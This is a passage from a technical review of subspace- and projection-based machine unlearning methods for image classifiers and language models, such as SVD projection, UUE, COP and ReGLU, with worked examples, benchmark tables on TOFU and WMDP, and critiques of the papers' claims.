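RMU and its successors mostly determine what an edit outputs, whereas subspace methods control which input directions it acts on. Subspace methods record a layer's activations on the forget or retain set and find the directions these activations occupy. Some then delete the forget set's directions, while others prevent any edit along the retain set's directions.

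### Deleting a class from an image classifier

Kodge and colleagues (2024) removed whole classes from image classifiers without gradient training. They used SVD to estimate a forget subspace from activations on the unwanted class and a retain subspace from activations on the other classes. They then removed the part of the forget subspace that it shared with the retain subspace, and projected the rest out of the weights.

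Suppose a layer's inputs have three coordinates, and the retained images fill the first two axes. The forgotten class occupies the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Deleting both would also delete the first axis, which the retained images need. Subtracting the retained part from each direction leaves nothing of the first and (0, 0, 0.8) of the second, so the edit deletes only the third axis. In the simplest form of the edit, Q is that axis and the new weights are W(I − QQᵀ). The layer's output for retained images stays the same, and a forgotten image with the activation (2, 0.6, 0.8) now produces the same output as (2, 0.6, 0). The edit removes 13% of that activation's squared length (0.64 out of 5).

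Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested this SVD method on ResNet image classifiers. It removed single classes well. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.0% to zero on the removed class and from 94.0% to 92.0% on the other nine. It did much worse when removing several classes at once. The model still correctly classified 57.4% of images from the classes it was meant to forget when there were three from CIFAR-10, 55.6% when there were ten from CIFAR-100, and 59.0% when there were 20 from Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy on the retained classes barely changed in these three runs. A larger group of classes probably shares more directions with the rest, which leaves less to delete, although more aggressive settings might also have removed more.

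### What a new classifier can recover

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a removed class had disappeared from the network's activations or only from its answers. They froze everything before the final layer and trained a new linear classifier on images of all classes, including the forgotten one. As a second test, they assigned each image to the class with the nearest average activation. The table gives accuracy (%) after one CIFAR-10 class was removed.

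| | Retained classes, model's own answer | Forgotten class, model's own answer | Forgotten class, new linear classifier | Forgotten class, nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained | 94.7 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 47.1 |
| SVD projection | 92.0 | 0.0 | 61.8 | 34.5 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.9 | 0.0 | 67.1 | 52.0 |
| SCRUB | 91.4 | 0.0 | 74.8 | 55.3 |
| UNSIR | 91.8 | 0.5 | 85.3 | 62.7 |
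| Random labels | 92.9 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.3 |
| SalUn | 93.2 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 |

NegGrad+ is a version of gradient difference. UNSIR uses specially constructed noise to damage the network's knowledge of the forgotten class, then repairs the network by training it on retained images. The random-label method trains the network on wrong labels for the forgotten images, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those images.

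A new linear classifier recognised 77.4% of the forgotten class's images from the activations of the retrained model, which was trained without that class. Features that a network learns for cats and trucks also help to distinguish airplanes, so a high score on this test doesn't prove that a network retains information from the forgotten class. It is more useful to compare the score with the retrained model's. By that standard, SVD projection, NegGrad+ and SCRUB did well here, while random labels and SalUn hardly changed the activations.

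The other experiments were less favourable. Gao and colleagues tested six settings, removing one or several classes from each of three datasets. In four of them, every method in the table left the forgotten classes easier to recover than retraining did. The difference was largest for 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, where the new classifier scored 30.4% on the retrained model and between 54.7% and 63.6% on the unlearned ones. The result went the other way for a single class of CIFAR-100, where the retrained model scored 85.2%, above even the original model's 75.0%. A CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so such a result may depend heavily on which class is removed.

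A network can stop predicting a class while still separating its images from those of other classes, because the prediction also depends on the final layer. This layer has one weight vector per class, and the network predicts the class whose vector best matches the activation. In a thoroughly trained classifier, each class's activations cluster around their average, and the class's weight vector points along that average. Gao and colleagues found that this alignment largely survived unlearning for the retained classes, but the forgotten class's vector had turned away from the average of that class's activations.

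For example, suppose three classes have average activations of (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and each class's weight vector equals its average. If unlearning reverses the first weight vector to (−1, 0), an image at (1, 0) scores −1 for its own class and −0.5 for each of the others. The model then misclassifies the image, although its activation has not changed. Gao and colleagues prove that gradient ascent produces such a reversal if the activations stay fixed and the classes are perfectly clustered and evenly spread.

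They then ran the methods on the final layer alone. SVD projection reduced accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 0.01% and kept 93.5% accuracy on the others, slightly better than when it edited the whole network. The earlier layers were unchanged, so the forgotten class remained exactly as separable in their activations as before. Ordinary accuracy scores don't show whether an edit has changed those activations.

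Gao and colleagues fix each weight vector to the current average of its class so that it can't turn away. Adding this to UNSIR lowered the new classifier's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31.2%, but the model's own accuracy on that class was still 12.9%. When it was added to random labels, the model still classified 80.7% of the forgotten class correctly. Gao and colleagues say that their versions consistently leave less information about the forgotten class in the activations than retraining does, but only the UNSIR version did so in all six settings. It is also unclear why less should be better. If the aim is to match a model that never saw airplanes, a model that separates airplanes far worse than that one has lost features it would have had.

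### A direction averaged over neighbours

Pathak and Das (2026), in *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning*, claim that projection can remove a class from the activations irreversibly. They link each image to the eight images with the most similar activations and replace its activation with a weighted average over itself and its neighbours. Averaging the results over the forgotten class and scaling to length one gives a direction g. They then train the last part of the network for three epochs to minimise

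average of (f(x)ᵀg)² over forgotten images + 0.5 · ordinary loss over retained images

where f(x) is the activation for image x. The first term pushes forgotten activations to be perpendicular to g.

They never subtract the retained average, so g also contains what all the classes share. Suppose the forgotten average is (4, 3) and the retained average is (4, −3). Then g is (0.8, 0.6), and the two averages have components of 5 and 1.4 along it. If training moves the forgotten component to zero and leaves the retained one unchanged, the difference between them changes from 3.6 to −1.4. A new linear classifier can use the reversed difference, whereas LEACE would have made the two averages equal.

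Forgetting was almost complete when measured by the model's own answers. For a large vision transformer, accuracy on the forgotten class was below 0.5% on all six image datasets. Accuracy on the retained classes fell by only half a point on CIFAR-10, but by 5.5 points on Flowers102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. The method also worked on speech. After it removed one of the 1,211 speakers in VoxCeleb1 from a speech model, accuracy on that speaker fell from 95.6% to 0.3%, while accuracy on the others fell from 93.5% to 93.1%. On CIFAR-10, the method took 32 seconds and the fastest competing method took 246, a speedup of about eight times, which is less than the 10 to 20 times that Pathak and Das claim.

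Their ablations are harder to explain. On a ResNet-18, the full method left 0.2% accuracy on the forgotten class, and projecting out g without training left 9.4%. Without the averaging over neighbours, accuracy was 46.8%, almost the same as when they dropped the projection term (48.7%). Most of an image's neighbours should belong to its own class, so averaging over them first should hardly change the class average, yet the method depends heavily on this step.

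Pathak and Das also trained a new linear classifier on the edited activations, and it scored 10.2% on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and 1.1% on CIFAR-100. They take both numbers as chance level and conclude that no linearly decodable information about the forgotten class remains. We should be careful with this result because they describe the classifier as separating the forgotten class from the retained ones, and chance on such a two-way test would not be 10%. They also report 16.4% for SalUn on CIFAR-10, whereas Gao and colleagues measured 92.6% with the same kind of network.

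Other measurements in the same paper suggest a smaller change. The silhouette score, which measures how tightly classes cluster and how far apart they lie, fell only from 0.301 to 0.246. The average activation for airplanes, the forgotten class, moved further from the averages for most other classes, which would normally make airplanes easier to separate. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a network that had never seen the forgotten class still reached 77.4%, so a fall to chance after three epochs of training against one direction needs independent confirmation.

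### Editing only where retained data are absent

Null-space methods start from the retain set and allow edits only along input directions that retained activations hardly use.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* builds this into a method for language models called UUE. In several middle layers, it inserts an adapter, a square matrix U, after the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The adapter turns that part's output h into Uh. U starts as the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, and unlearning replaces U with U + E.

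To find the permitted edits, the method collects the outputs h for all retained tokens as the columns of a matrix H_R and computes the eigenvectors of H_RH_Rᵀ. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the sum of the squared components of the retained activations along it. The method keeps the directions whose eigenvalues lie below a threshold γ. With these directions as the columns of W₂, it forms the projection N = W₂W₂ᵀ and allows only edits that satisfy E = EN. The total change to the retained activations then obeys

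‖EH_R‖ ≤ √γ · ‖E‖

so the protection is approximate, and it gets weaker as the edit gets larger.

Suppose the retained activations fill the first two axes of a three-dimensional space and have no component along the third. N then keeps only the third coordinate. A forget activation of (2, 1, 0.5) has a squared length of 5.25, and N reduces it to (0, 0, 0.5), which has a squared length of 0.25. Only about 5% of the activation's squared length is available for editing. If its third coordinate were zero, no permitted update could change it. The paper states that when NH_F = 0, where H_F holds the forget activations, every permitted edit leaves them unchanged.

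The 5% limits what the edit can respond to, but not how much it can change the output. If E has (−8, −4, −2) as its third column and zeros elsewhere, it adds (−4, −2, −1) to the activation, which reverses it. An unrestricted edit could do this with a matrix 4.6 times smaller. The larger matrix also magnifies any small retained component that fell below the threshold. It adds the same vector to every activation whose third coordinate is 0.5, including those for harmless texts on subjects that the retain sample missed.

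### The UUE update and its results

UUE needs something to push the forget activations towards. For each forgotten token, it first finds an addition to h that makes the original answer more likely, and it calls the resulting activation a. It then aims for −a, the opposite point. Moving away from a without a target would have no natural end, as with gradient ascent. If A_F holds these vectors, the method minimises

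‖(U + E)H_F + A_F‖² + λ‖E‖²

over the permitted edits. The solution needs no training loop:

E = −(UH_F + A_F)H_FᵀN(H_FH_FᵀN + λI)⁻¹

For a single token with U = I and a = h, this edit changes the activation by −2h · s/(s + λ), where s is the squared length of Nh. In the example, s is 0.25, so with λ = 0.25 the change is −h and the activation becomes zero. Without the projection, s would be 5.25 and the activation would become −0.91h, close to the target. For a given λ, the edit is weaker when less of the activation lies in the null space.

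The paper tested UUE on TOFU. These are the results for removing 5% of the authors from Llama-2-7B.

| | Forget ROUGE | Retain ROUGE | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Retrained | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Gradient difference | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| UUE | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.58 |

UUE's retain score is 41 points above its forget score, the largest gap of any unlearning method in the comparison. The gap is 11 points for RMU and 58 for the retrained model. However, UUE's forget quality was only 4 × 10⁻⁸, so its result was still easy to distinguish from a retrained model in the test. When two authors were removed instead of ten, forget quality reached 0.027 on this model and 0.054 on Phi-1.5.

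Some of the answers also don't resemble a retrained model's. When asked where a forgotten author was born, the edited Phi-1.5 replied, "I can't reliably the birthplace." The paper acknowledges that several such answers are incomplete or incoherent. Broken sentences score as well on ROUGE as plausible wrong guesses.

The results depend on both the projection and the choice of layers. Replacing N with the identity matrix, which permits every edit, substantially lowered utility and retain ROUGE and also worsened forget quality. In Phi-1.5, editing layers 1 to 6 instead of layers 10 to 15 lowered retain ROUGE from 0.92 to 0.67. Editing layers 18 to 23 left forget ROUGE at 0.66, compared with 0.32 for layers 10 to 15.

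The threshold mattered much less. As γ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, forget ROUGE fell only from 0.33 to 0.32, while utility fell from 0.52 to 0.50. But γ is hard to interpret. The eigenvalues are sums over all the retained tokens and grow with the size of the retain set, so the same γ would allow fewer directions with a larger sample. The paper does not report how many directions passed the threshold, or what share of the forget activations lay along them. Those numbers would show how close UUE comes to its limit in practice.

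UUE did less well on hazardous knowledge. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 37.0% on WMDP biology and 33.8% on cybersecurity, while MMLU fell from 60.8% to 48.7%. These results are worse on every measure than the four other groups' RMU runs on this model. UUE did better on biology and MMLU than the paper's own RMU run, but that run is a weak baseline, with 40.9% on biology, 30.4% on cybersecurity and 42.4% on MMLU.

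The comparison on the larger Yi-34B-Chat has a similar problem. The RMU scores for cybersecurity (29.0%) and MMLU (70.6%) match those Li and colleagues reported for Yi-34B, but the biology score is 51.2%, while they reported 30.7%. UUE's biology score of 45.2% is better than 51.2% but much worse than 30.7%.

Zephyr's MMLU score fell by 12 points, which shows that the formula guarantees little outside the retain sample. Exam questions probably use directions that the sample's Wikitext articles rarely use. In a separate test on TOFU, utility held up after moderate cuts to the number of Wikitext examples but fell when few were left, while forgetting hardly changed.

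Anyone who has the model's files can also easily undo UUE's edit by removing the adapters, which restores the original computation. Merging each adapter into the preceding matrix would prevent this, but the paper doesn't test whether relearning would bring the knowledge back.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, use a fixed number of directions instead of a threshold. They want a model that processes both images and text to stop recognising a person's face but keep the facts it knows about that person. They therefore freeze the language model and add LoRA updates BA to the part that processes images. The rows of A are the directions with the smallest retained eigenvalues, and only B changes in training. For a retained activation x, Ax is close to zero, so BAx is too.

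Choosing a fixed number of directions guarantees that some are available, even if the retained data make real use of them. Using a threshold avoids those directions but may leave too few. Both rules ignore the forget set, so they can select directions that the forgotten data do not use either. ReGLU, from Xiao and colleagues, takes both the forgotten and the retained data into account.

### Removal requests that arrive in sequence

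People ask for their data to be removed at different times, and each new edit can bring back what an earlier one removed, or push the earlier removal further than necessary and damage the model. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent both problems with continual orthogonal projection (COP), which protects the results of earlier removals.

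After each request, COP stores the leading directions of the forget set's activations at the input of every linear layer. It then replaces the gradient G of a later request with G(I − VVᵀ), where the columns of V are all the directions stored so far. Saha and colleagues use the same projection to protect old tasks in continual learning, and COP applies it to earlier forget sets. COP projects the gradients of both the forget and retain losses, because training on retained data could otherwise restore forgotten answers.

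Belieni and colleagues prove that the model's output on an earlier forget example stays exactly the same if the projection applies to the final weight change, every trainable weight belongs to a projected linear layer, and every layer's input for that example lies in the stored subspace. Their experiments do not fully meet any of these conditions. The AdamW optimiser rescales the step after the projection, the token embeddings and normalisation weights change without projection, and COP stores at most 256 directions per layer for each request. Rephrased questions about a forgotten author may also produce activations outside the stored subspace. COP does not directly protect retained data, so only the retain loss protects them.

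In the main test, Belieni and colleagues removed ten TOFU authors in five requests, with two authors per request. The table shows the results after the last request, first without COP and then with it, for Llama-3.2 models with one and three billion weights. Before unlearning, utility was 0.60 for the smaller model and 0.67 for the larger.

| | 1B, forget ROUGE | 1B, utility | 3B, forget ROUGE | 3B, utility |
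|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.17 → 0.34 | 0.16 → 0.46 | 0.07 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.32 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.21 → 0.33 | 0.46 → 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.36 → 0.38 | 0.55 → 0.60 |
| Training on refusals | 0.02 → 0.10 | 0.04 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.06 → 0.48 |

COP prevented the collapse of gradient difference and refusal training, and it raised utility in all eight cases. Some of the differences also reflect tuning, because Belieni and colleagues chose the best settings separately for the versions with and without COP. COP has no stored directions during the first request, so each method should perform the same with and without it after that request. Gradient difference and SimNPO nearly did, but NPO on the larger model had a utility of 0.66 without COP and 0.61 with it.

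Protecting the activations of forgotten authors also preserves knowledge of retained ones, probably because the two sets of TOFU questions look alike, so the stored directions contain much of what they share. Utility also rose as COP stored more directions, which fits this explanation. But the projection also makes updates smaller, which alone would reduce the damage. Belieni and colleagues tried three learning rates for each method, which partly addresses this. A better control would be to store the same number of directions from retained questions. If utility rose just as much, the protection would depend little on the directions coming from earlier removals.

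COP's benefit extends beyond invented authors to RWKU, a benchmark about real people whom the model learned about in its original training. There, COP raised SimNPO's final utility from 0.62 to 0.72, with forget ROUGE almost unchanged at 0.15. With NPO, it lowered forget ROUGE from 0.12 to 0.04 at about the same utility. Belieni and colleagues measured forgetting on the same questions they used for unlearning, ran each experiment once, and did no relearning test.

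Each request also uses up directions that later edits would need. The residual stream of the smaller Llama model has 2,048 coordinates, so eight requests that each stored 256 directions would fill it, and COP could no longer change any matrix that reads from it. A request can fail earlier if its forget activations already lie in the stored subspace. New removals still worked in the five requests that Belieni and colleagues tested.

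In *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) removed 30 classes of CIFAR-100 one after another, enough for the problem to appear. They edited only the 64-input final layer of a small ResNet. For each class, they trained a rank-four update to recognise the class and then subtracted the update from the weights. They kept each new update's input directions perpendicular to those of all the earlier ones.

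| | Retained accuracy | Forgotten accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 classes, perpendicular updates | 58.0 | 33.8 |
| 30 classes, perpendicular updates | 58.1 | 53.8 |
| 5 classes, unrestricted updates | 48.8 | 0.0 |
| 30 classes, unrestricted updates | 12.7 | 0.8 |

The perpendicular updates kept accuracy on the retained classes close to the original 60.4%, but after 30 removals the model had also kept most of its accuracy on the forgotten classes. Rahulamathavan and colleagues nevertheless describe the unlearning as strong. At four directions per class, 64 inputs have room for only 16 classes, and the free space did stop shrinking at around the sixteenth removal, with about 23 dimensions left by the paper's count. Lack of space can't fully explain the incomplete forgetting, because the first five classes used at most 20 directions and the model still recognised a third of their images. The classes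 probably share directions, so earlier updates have already used some of the directions required to remove a later class.

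## ReGLU, a subspace from the difference of two covariances

Unlike null-space methods, ReGLU (representation-guided low-rank unlearning) uses both the forget set and the retain set to choose its directions. Xiao and colleagues measure how much the forget set's activations spread along each direction and subtract the same measure for the retain set. They start a LoRA update from the directions with the largest difference. The main competing methods, FILA and VILA, also start LoRA from a comparison of the two sets, but they compare individual weights instead of directions.

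### FILA and VILA

LoRA normally starts with B at zero, so the update BA does nothing until training changes it. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* that this initialization works poorly for unlearning. With gradient difference, small GPT-Neo models often failed to forget enough within 20 epochs, and longer or faster training damaged their general abilities. Their method, FILA, instead splits each weight matrix W into a trainable part BA and a frozen remainder W − BA. The two parts add up to W, so the model starts unchanged.

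FILA chooses that part by Fisher information, here the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to a weight. It divides each weight's Fisher information on the forget set by its Fisher information on the retain set, then looks for the low-rank BA that best reproduces the weights with high ratios. To solve this without iteration, it gives all the weights in a row the same importance. If W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 2) and BA is limited to rank one, ordinary SVD would put the larger first row in BA. If the rows have importances of 1 and 9, FILA multiplies them by the square roots, 1 and 3. The second row becomes (0, 6), so it goes into BA instead.

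Cha and colleagues also replaced gradient ascent with the inverted hinge loss, 1 + p − p′, where p is the probability of the token to be forgotten and p′ is the probability of the most likely alternative. The loss is 1.85 when p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.05, and falls to 0.15 when those values are swapped. It cannot fall below zero, so it doesn't push the model towards collapse the way gradient ascent does.

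In *Improving Fisher Information Estimation and Efficiency for LoRA-based LLM Unlearning*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) object that Fisher information measures the variance of the gradient only when the average gradient is zero, which is rarely true on a forget set. Their method, VILA, subtracts the squared average gradient from the Fisher information. If two forget examples give a weight the gradients 3 and −3, Fisher information and VILA's score are both 9. If the gradients are 3 and 3, Fisher information is still 9 but VILA's score is 0. Discarding the weight in the second case seems odd, since one change to it would raise the loss on both examples. Even so, on Phi-1.5 with the inverted hinge loss, the correction improved FILA's average log forget quality on TOFU from −3.1 to −1.0.

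Xiao and colleagues reject both scores because of superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more concepts than they have coordinates. One weight is then involved in many concepts, and a weight that looks specific to the forget set may matter for knowledge missing from the retain sample. They expect activation subspaces to separate more cleanly. But superposition affects directions too. Three concepts in a two-dimensional space can't all be at right angles to each other, so removing one disturbs at least one other. Superposition is a good reason not to trust single weights, but it doesn't show that a subspace will isolate the target. Fisher scores remain in use, for example in *FIRM* (2026), a method for unlearning across several clients whose updates a server combines.

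### The objective and the theorem

For a layer that computes h = W₀x, Xiao and colleagues want an update ΔW that maximises

(1 − b) · average of ‖ΔWx‖² over the forget set − b · average of ‖ΔWx‖² over the retain set

where b lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of the retained data. They take the solution from Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, who designed it for fine-tuning a model on a new task without losing old knowledge. It covers only updates of the form ΔW = QQᵀW₀, where the r columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors. The proof has three steps.

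For an update of this form, ΔWx = QQᵀh, the projection of the layer's output h onto the subspace. The squared length of this projection is the sum of (qᵀh)² over the columns q of Q.

The average of (qᵀh)² over a dataset is qᵀ Cov q, where Cov is the average of hhᵀ. The objective is therefore the sum of qᵀDq over the columns, with

D = (1 − b)Cov_F − b Cov_R

D is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors, and qᵀDq for any unit vector q is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. Across r perpendicular unit vectors, the total weight on any single eigenvalue is at most one. The sum of their qᵀDq values is therefore at most the sum of the r largest eigenvalues, and the matching eigenvectors reach this maximum.

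ReGLU sets B = Q and A = QᵀW₀, with a default rank of 32, and freezes W₀ − BA. This preparation needs only forward passes and an eigenvalue calculation. For 10% of TOFU on Llama-2-7B, it took 0.51 GPU hours, or 0.12 with a faster approximate SVD, compared with 0.81 for VILA and 23.3 for FILA. Kim and colleagues measured about two GPU hours for retraining the model.

Xiao and colleagues state that this choice maximises their original objective, but it does so only among projections of W₀. Without that restriction there is generally no maximum, because doubling ΔW quadruples any positive value. If we instead fix the total size of ΔW, the best update is a rank-one matrix. Its input direction is the leading eigenvector of the same difference computed from the layer's inputs, and its output direction can be anything. The objective therefore determines an edit's input direction, while ReGLU's theorem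 selects output directions.

The model's output also doesn't change at the start, because the frozen remainder exactly offsets BA. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the theorem maximises the amount of forget-set output that passes through the trainable part, minus the amount of retained output. The chosen subspace does give some protection on the input side. The first gradient for B is the output error times (Qᵀh)ᵀ, so a forget step on B affects a retained text only to the extent that the forget and retained outputs overlap inside the subspace. The gradient for A contains the whole input x, and there the subspace limits only where the change appears.

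Even this protection weakens as training changes the two matrices, a limitation Luo and colleagues acknowledge. The low-rank version of the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* avoids this by multiplying every update by a fixed null-space projection on the input side throughout training.

### When the shared axis wins

Subtracting variances favours directions where both numbers are large. Suppose a shared axis has a variance of 10 on the forget set and 4 on the retain set, and a specific axis has 1 and 0.1. The forget variance is 2.5 times the retain variance on the shared axis and ten times on the specific one. These are their scores:

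| b | Shared axis | Specific axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | −2.6 | 0.01 |

At b = 0.5, the method picks the shared axis if it can choose only one. It switches to the specific axis when 10 − 14b falls below 1 − 1.1b, which happens when b exceeds 9/12.9, or about 0.70. ReGLU chooses 32 directions, so it could take both axes here, but in a real layer many shared axes may rank ahead of a specific one. Ranking by the ratio of the variances would put the specific axis above the shared one. It would also rank some axes with almost no variance highly, because dividing by a tiny variance can produce a huge ratio. Adding a small constant to the denominator would prevent this.

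When b is below 0.5, a direction with the same variance v in both sets still gets a positive score, (1 − 2b)v. ReGLU doesn't subtract the mean, so if both sets have an average output of length 10 in the same direction, that average alone adds 40 to the direction's score at b = 0.3.

Weak specific directions are also hard to estimate. Xiao and colleagues prove that the chosen subspace is stable if the gap between the last eigenvalue they keep and the next one exceeds the sampling error, and they bound that error. With 256 texts (the number Luo and colleagues used), 4,096 coordinates and 95% confidence, the bound for one covariance matrix is 0.37 times the largest squared length of an output. In the two-axis example, the bound is at least 4, far more than the specific axis's score of 0.45. Real errors are usually much smaller than such bounds, but the theorem does not guarantee stability for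 the directions that matter most for precision.

### The orthogonality loss

ReGLU adds a penalty during training to keep the update away from retained outputs. Xiao and colleagues take the 128 leading eigenvectors of Cov_R as the columns of a matrix P and minimise

L_forget + L_retain + λ‖BᵀP‖²

The last term is the sum of the squared dot products between the columns of B and those of P. It is zero when every column of B is perpendicular to every column of P, and the update then adds nothing along the main retained directions.

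An update that writes at right angles to the retained outputs can still change them. For example, if a retained text gives the output (3, 0) and the update adds the perpendicular vector (0, 4), the result is (3, 4), which has length five instead of three. Later layers may respond to the new component. A null-space constraint on the input side would have made the addition itself close to zero.

The penalty can also conflict with the starting point. In the two-axis example at b = 0.5, B starts along the shared axis, which is also the main retained direction, so the penalty shrinks it. The frozen remainder contributes nothing along that axis, so halving B also halves the shared component for retained texts, and only the retain loss counteracts this. There is no conflict if the starting directions are already perpendicular to P. Penalising the change from the starting matrices, rather than B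 itself, would also avoid it.

Xiao and colleagues checked the result on Llama-2-7B by comparing the columns of B with those of P. They report orthogonality scores of 0.87 for ReGLU, 0.82 for VILA and 0.70 for FILA, where 1 means fully perpendicular. Without the penalty, ReGLU also scored 0.82, so the covariance difference alone gave no advantage over VILA on this measure.

These scores can't come from the formula in the paper, which is one minus the average squared cosine over all pairs of columns. For a single column of B, the squared cosines with 128 perpendicular directions add up to at most one, so their average is at most 1/128 and the score can't fall below 0.992. If the paper added up the squared cosines instead of averaging them, ReGLU's columns have 13% of their squared length in the main retained directions, about four times the 3% expected for a random vector with 4,096 coordinates.

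### Results on TOFU

All the methods had to keep at least 95% of the original model's utility. The table gives log forget quality (higher is better) with the inverted hinge loss. The last two rows come from Kim and colleagues, who applied the same utility rule.

| | Llama-2-7B, 1% | 5% | 10% | Average | Phi-1.5, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −2.9 | −14.0 | −16.9 | −11.3 | −10.3 |
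| Standard LoRA | −2.9 | −14.3 | −16.6 | −11.3 | −8.4 |
| FILA | −2.2 | −11.2 | −7.5 | −6.9 | −7.4 |
| VILA | −2.5 | −8.2 | −11.1 | −7.2 | −7.8 |
| ReGLU | −0.7 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| FILA, run by Kim and colleagues | −3.3 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| VILA, run by Kim and colleagues | −1.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.3 |

ReGLU clearly leads in its own comparison, by 4.5 on Llama-2-7B. But both baselines scored higher than ReGLU on both models when Kim and colleagues ran them. The two groups used different ranks (8 and 32) and slightly different starting models, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, VILA's average differs by 6.6 between the groups, which is more than ReGLU's lead, so better tuning of the baselines could have reversed the ranking.

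When gradient difference replaced the inverted hinge loss, ReGLU's lead over FILA was small. ReGLU averaged −8.9 on Llama-2-7B against FILA's −9.7, and FILA was better on the 5% split for both models.

The usual forget-quality threshold of 0.05 is −1.3 on this logarithmic scale. On Llama-2-7B, ReGLU passes for 1% and 10% of the authors but fails badly for 5%, with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁶. Strangely, removing 20 authors works much better than removing ten. The stopping point may be part of the reason, since forgetting too much also lowers forget quality, as Cha and colleagues saw with FILA. Someone without a retrained model wouldn't know when to stop.

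### Results on hazardous knowledge

For the WMDP benchmark, Xiao and colleagues applied unlearning to Zephyr-7B and required the model to keep at least 95% of its original MMLU accuracy. The table shows accuracy (%) with gradient difference as the base loss, including versions of ReGLU with only one of its two components.

| | Biology | Cyber | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.7 | 44.5 | 54.6 |
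| Standard LoRA | 58.0 | 37.3 | 47.7 |
| FILA | 59.1 | 41.3 | 50.2 |
| VILA | 49.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| Covariance start only | 54.0 | 25.8 | 39.9 |
| Orthogonality loss only | 44.6 | 36.1 | 40.4 |
| ReGLU | 41.8 | 28.4 | 35.1 |

ReGLU has the lowest average, 35.1%, although VILA does slightly better on cybersecurity. That average combines results from two models. Xiao and colleagues tuned one for biology, with b = 0.7, and the other for cybersecurity, with b = 0.5 and three times the learning rate.

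The model still scores 41.8% on biology, which is almost 17 points above guessing and about 42% of its original margin over guessing. RMU, which Xiao and colleagues leave out because they compare only LoRA methods, brought the same model to about 30% on both subjects in a single run, with little loss on MMLU. Kim and colleagues' own run of VILA reached 37% on biology but left cybersecurity at 43%. LoRA may explain part of ReGLU's shortfall, since *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) found that it preserves utility better than full training but in some cases forgets slightly less.

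The ReGLU paper doesn't include a relearning test, either in the main text or in the appendices. It also doesn't report MMLU by subject, which would show any damage to neighbouring fields. Its evidence that the method separates forgotten from retained knowledge consists of benchmark scores, orthogonality scores, and a comparison of activation lengths at the start of training. In that comparison, ReGLU's trainable part responded much more strongly to forget texts than to retained ones, by a wider margin than in FILA or VILA. This confirms that the eigenvectors have the property stated in the theorem, but the comparison was made before any unlearning.

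### How much the contrast contributes

Xiao and colleagues see strong synergy between the two components, but there is little evidence of it in the results. With gradient difference, the covariance start lowered average accuracy by 7.8 points and the orthogonality loss by 7.3. Together they lowered it by 12.6, less than the sum of 15.1. With the inverted hinge loss, they lowered it by 3.2 and 2.2 points separately and by 5.8 together, slightly more than the sum. With gradient difference, the start helped mostly on cybersecurity and the orthogonality loss mostly on biology. Adding the orthogonality loss to the start weakened forgetting on cybersecurity, raising accuracy from 25.8% to 28.4%. The pattern was reversed with the inverted hinge loss, where the start lowered accuracy more on biology (3.7 points) than on cybersecurity (2.8), and the orthogonality loss lowered it more on cybersecurity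 (3.4) than on biology (0.9).

Varying b tests the contrast more directly, because a small b almost ignores the retained data when choosing the directions.

| | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 10%, log forget quality | −2.2 | −2.1 | −2.3 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| WMDP cyber accuracy (%) | 38.2 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 42.6 | 40.6 |

Xiao and colleagues consider b = 0.3 the best value. On TOFU, however, 0.1 works almost as well, so subtracting the retain covariance helps very little there. Higher values, which would favour specific axes in the two-axis example, made forgetting worse on both benchmarks. Forgetting may therefore depend on directions that the two sets share, and the retain loss may then repair the damage. That would fit the theorem, which favours shared directions at b = 0.3.

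The cybersecurity row is less reliable. At b = 0.5 it shows 36.6%, but the main experiment used the same b and reached 28.4%, a larger difference than the one between b = 0.3 and b = 0.5. Either some other setting differed in the sweep, or results vary that much between runs. The main TOFU search tried only 0.5 and 0.7, not 0.3.

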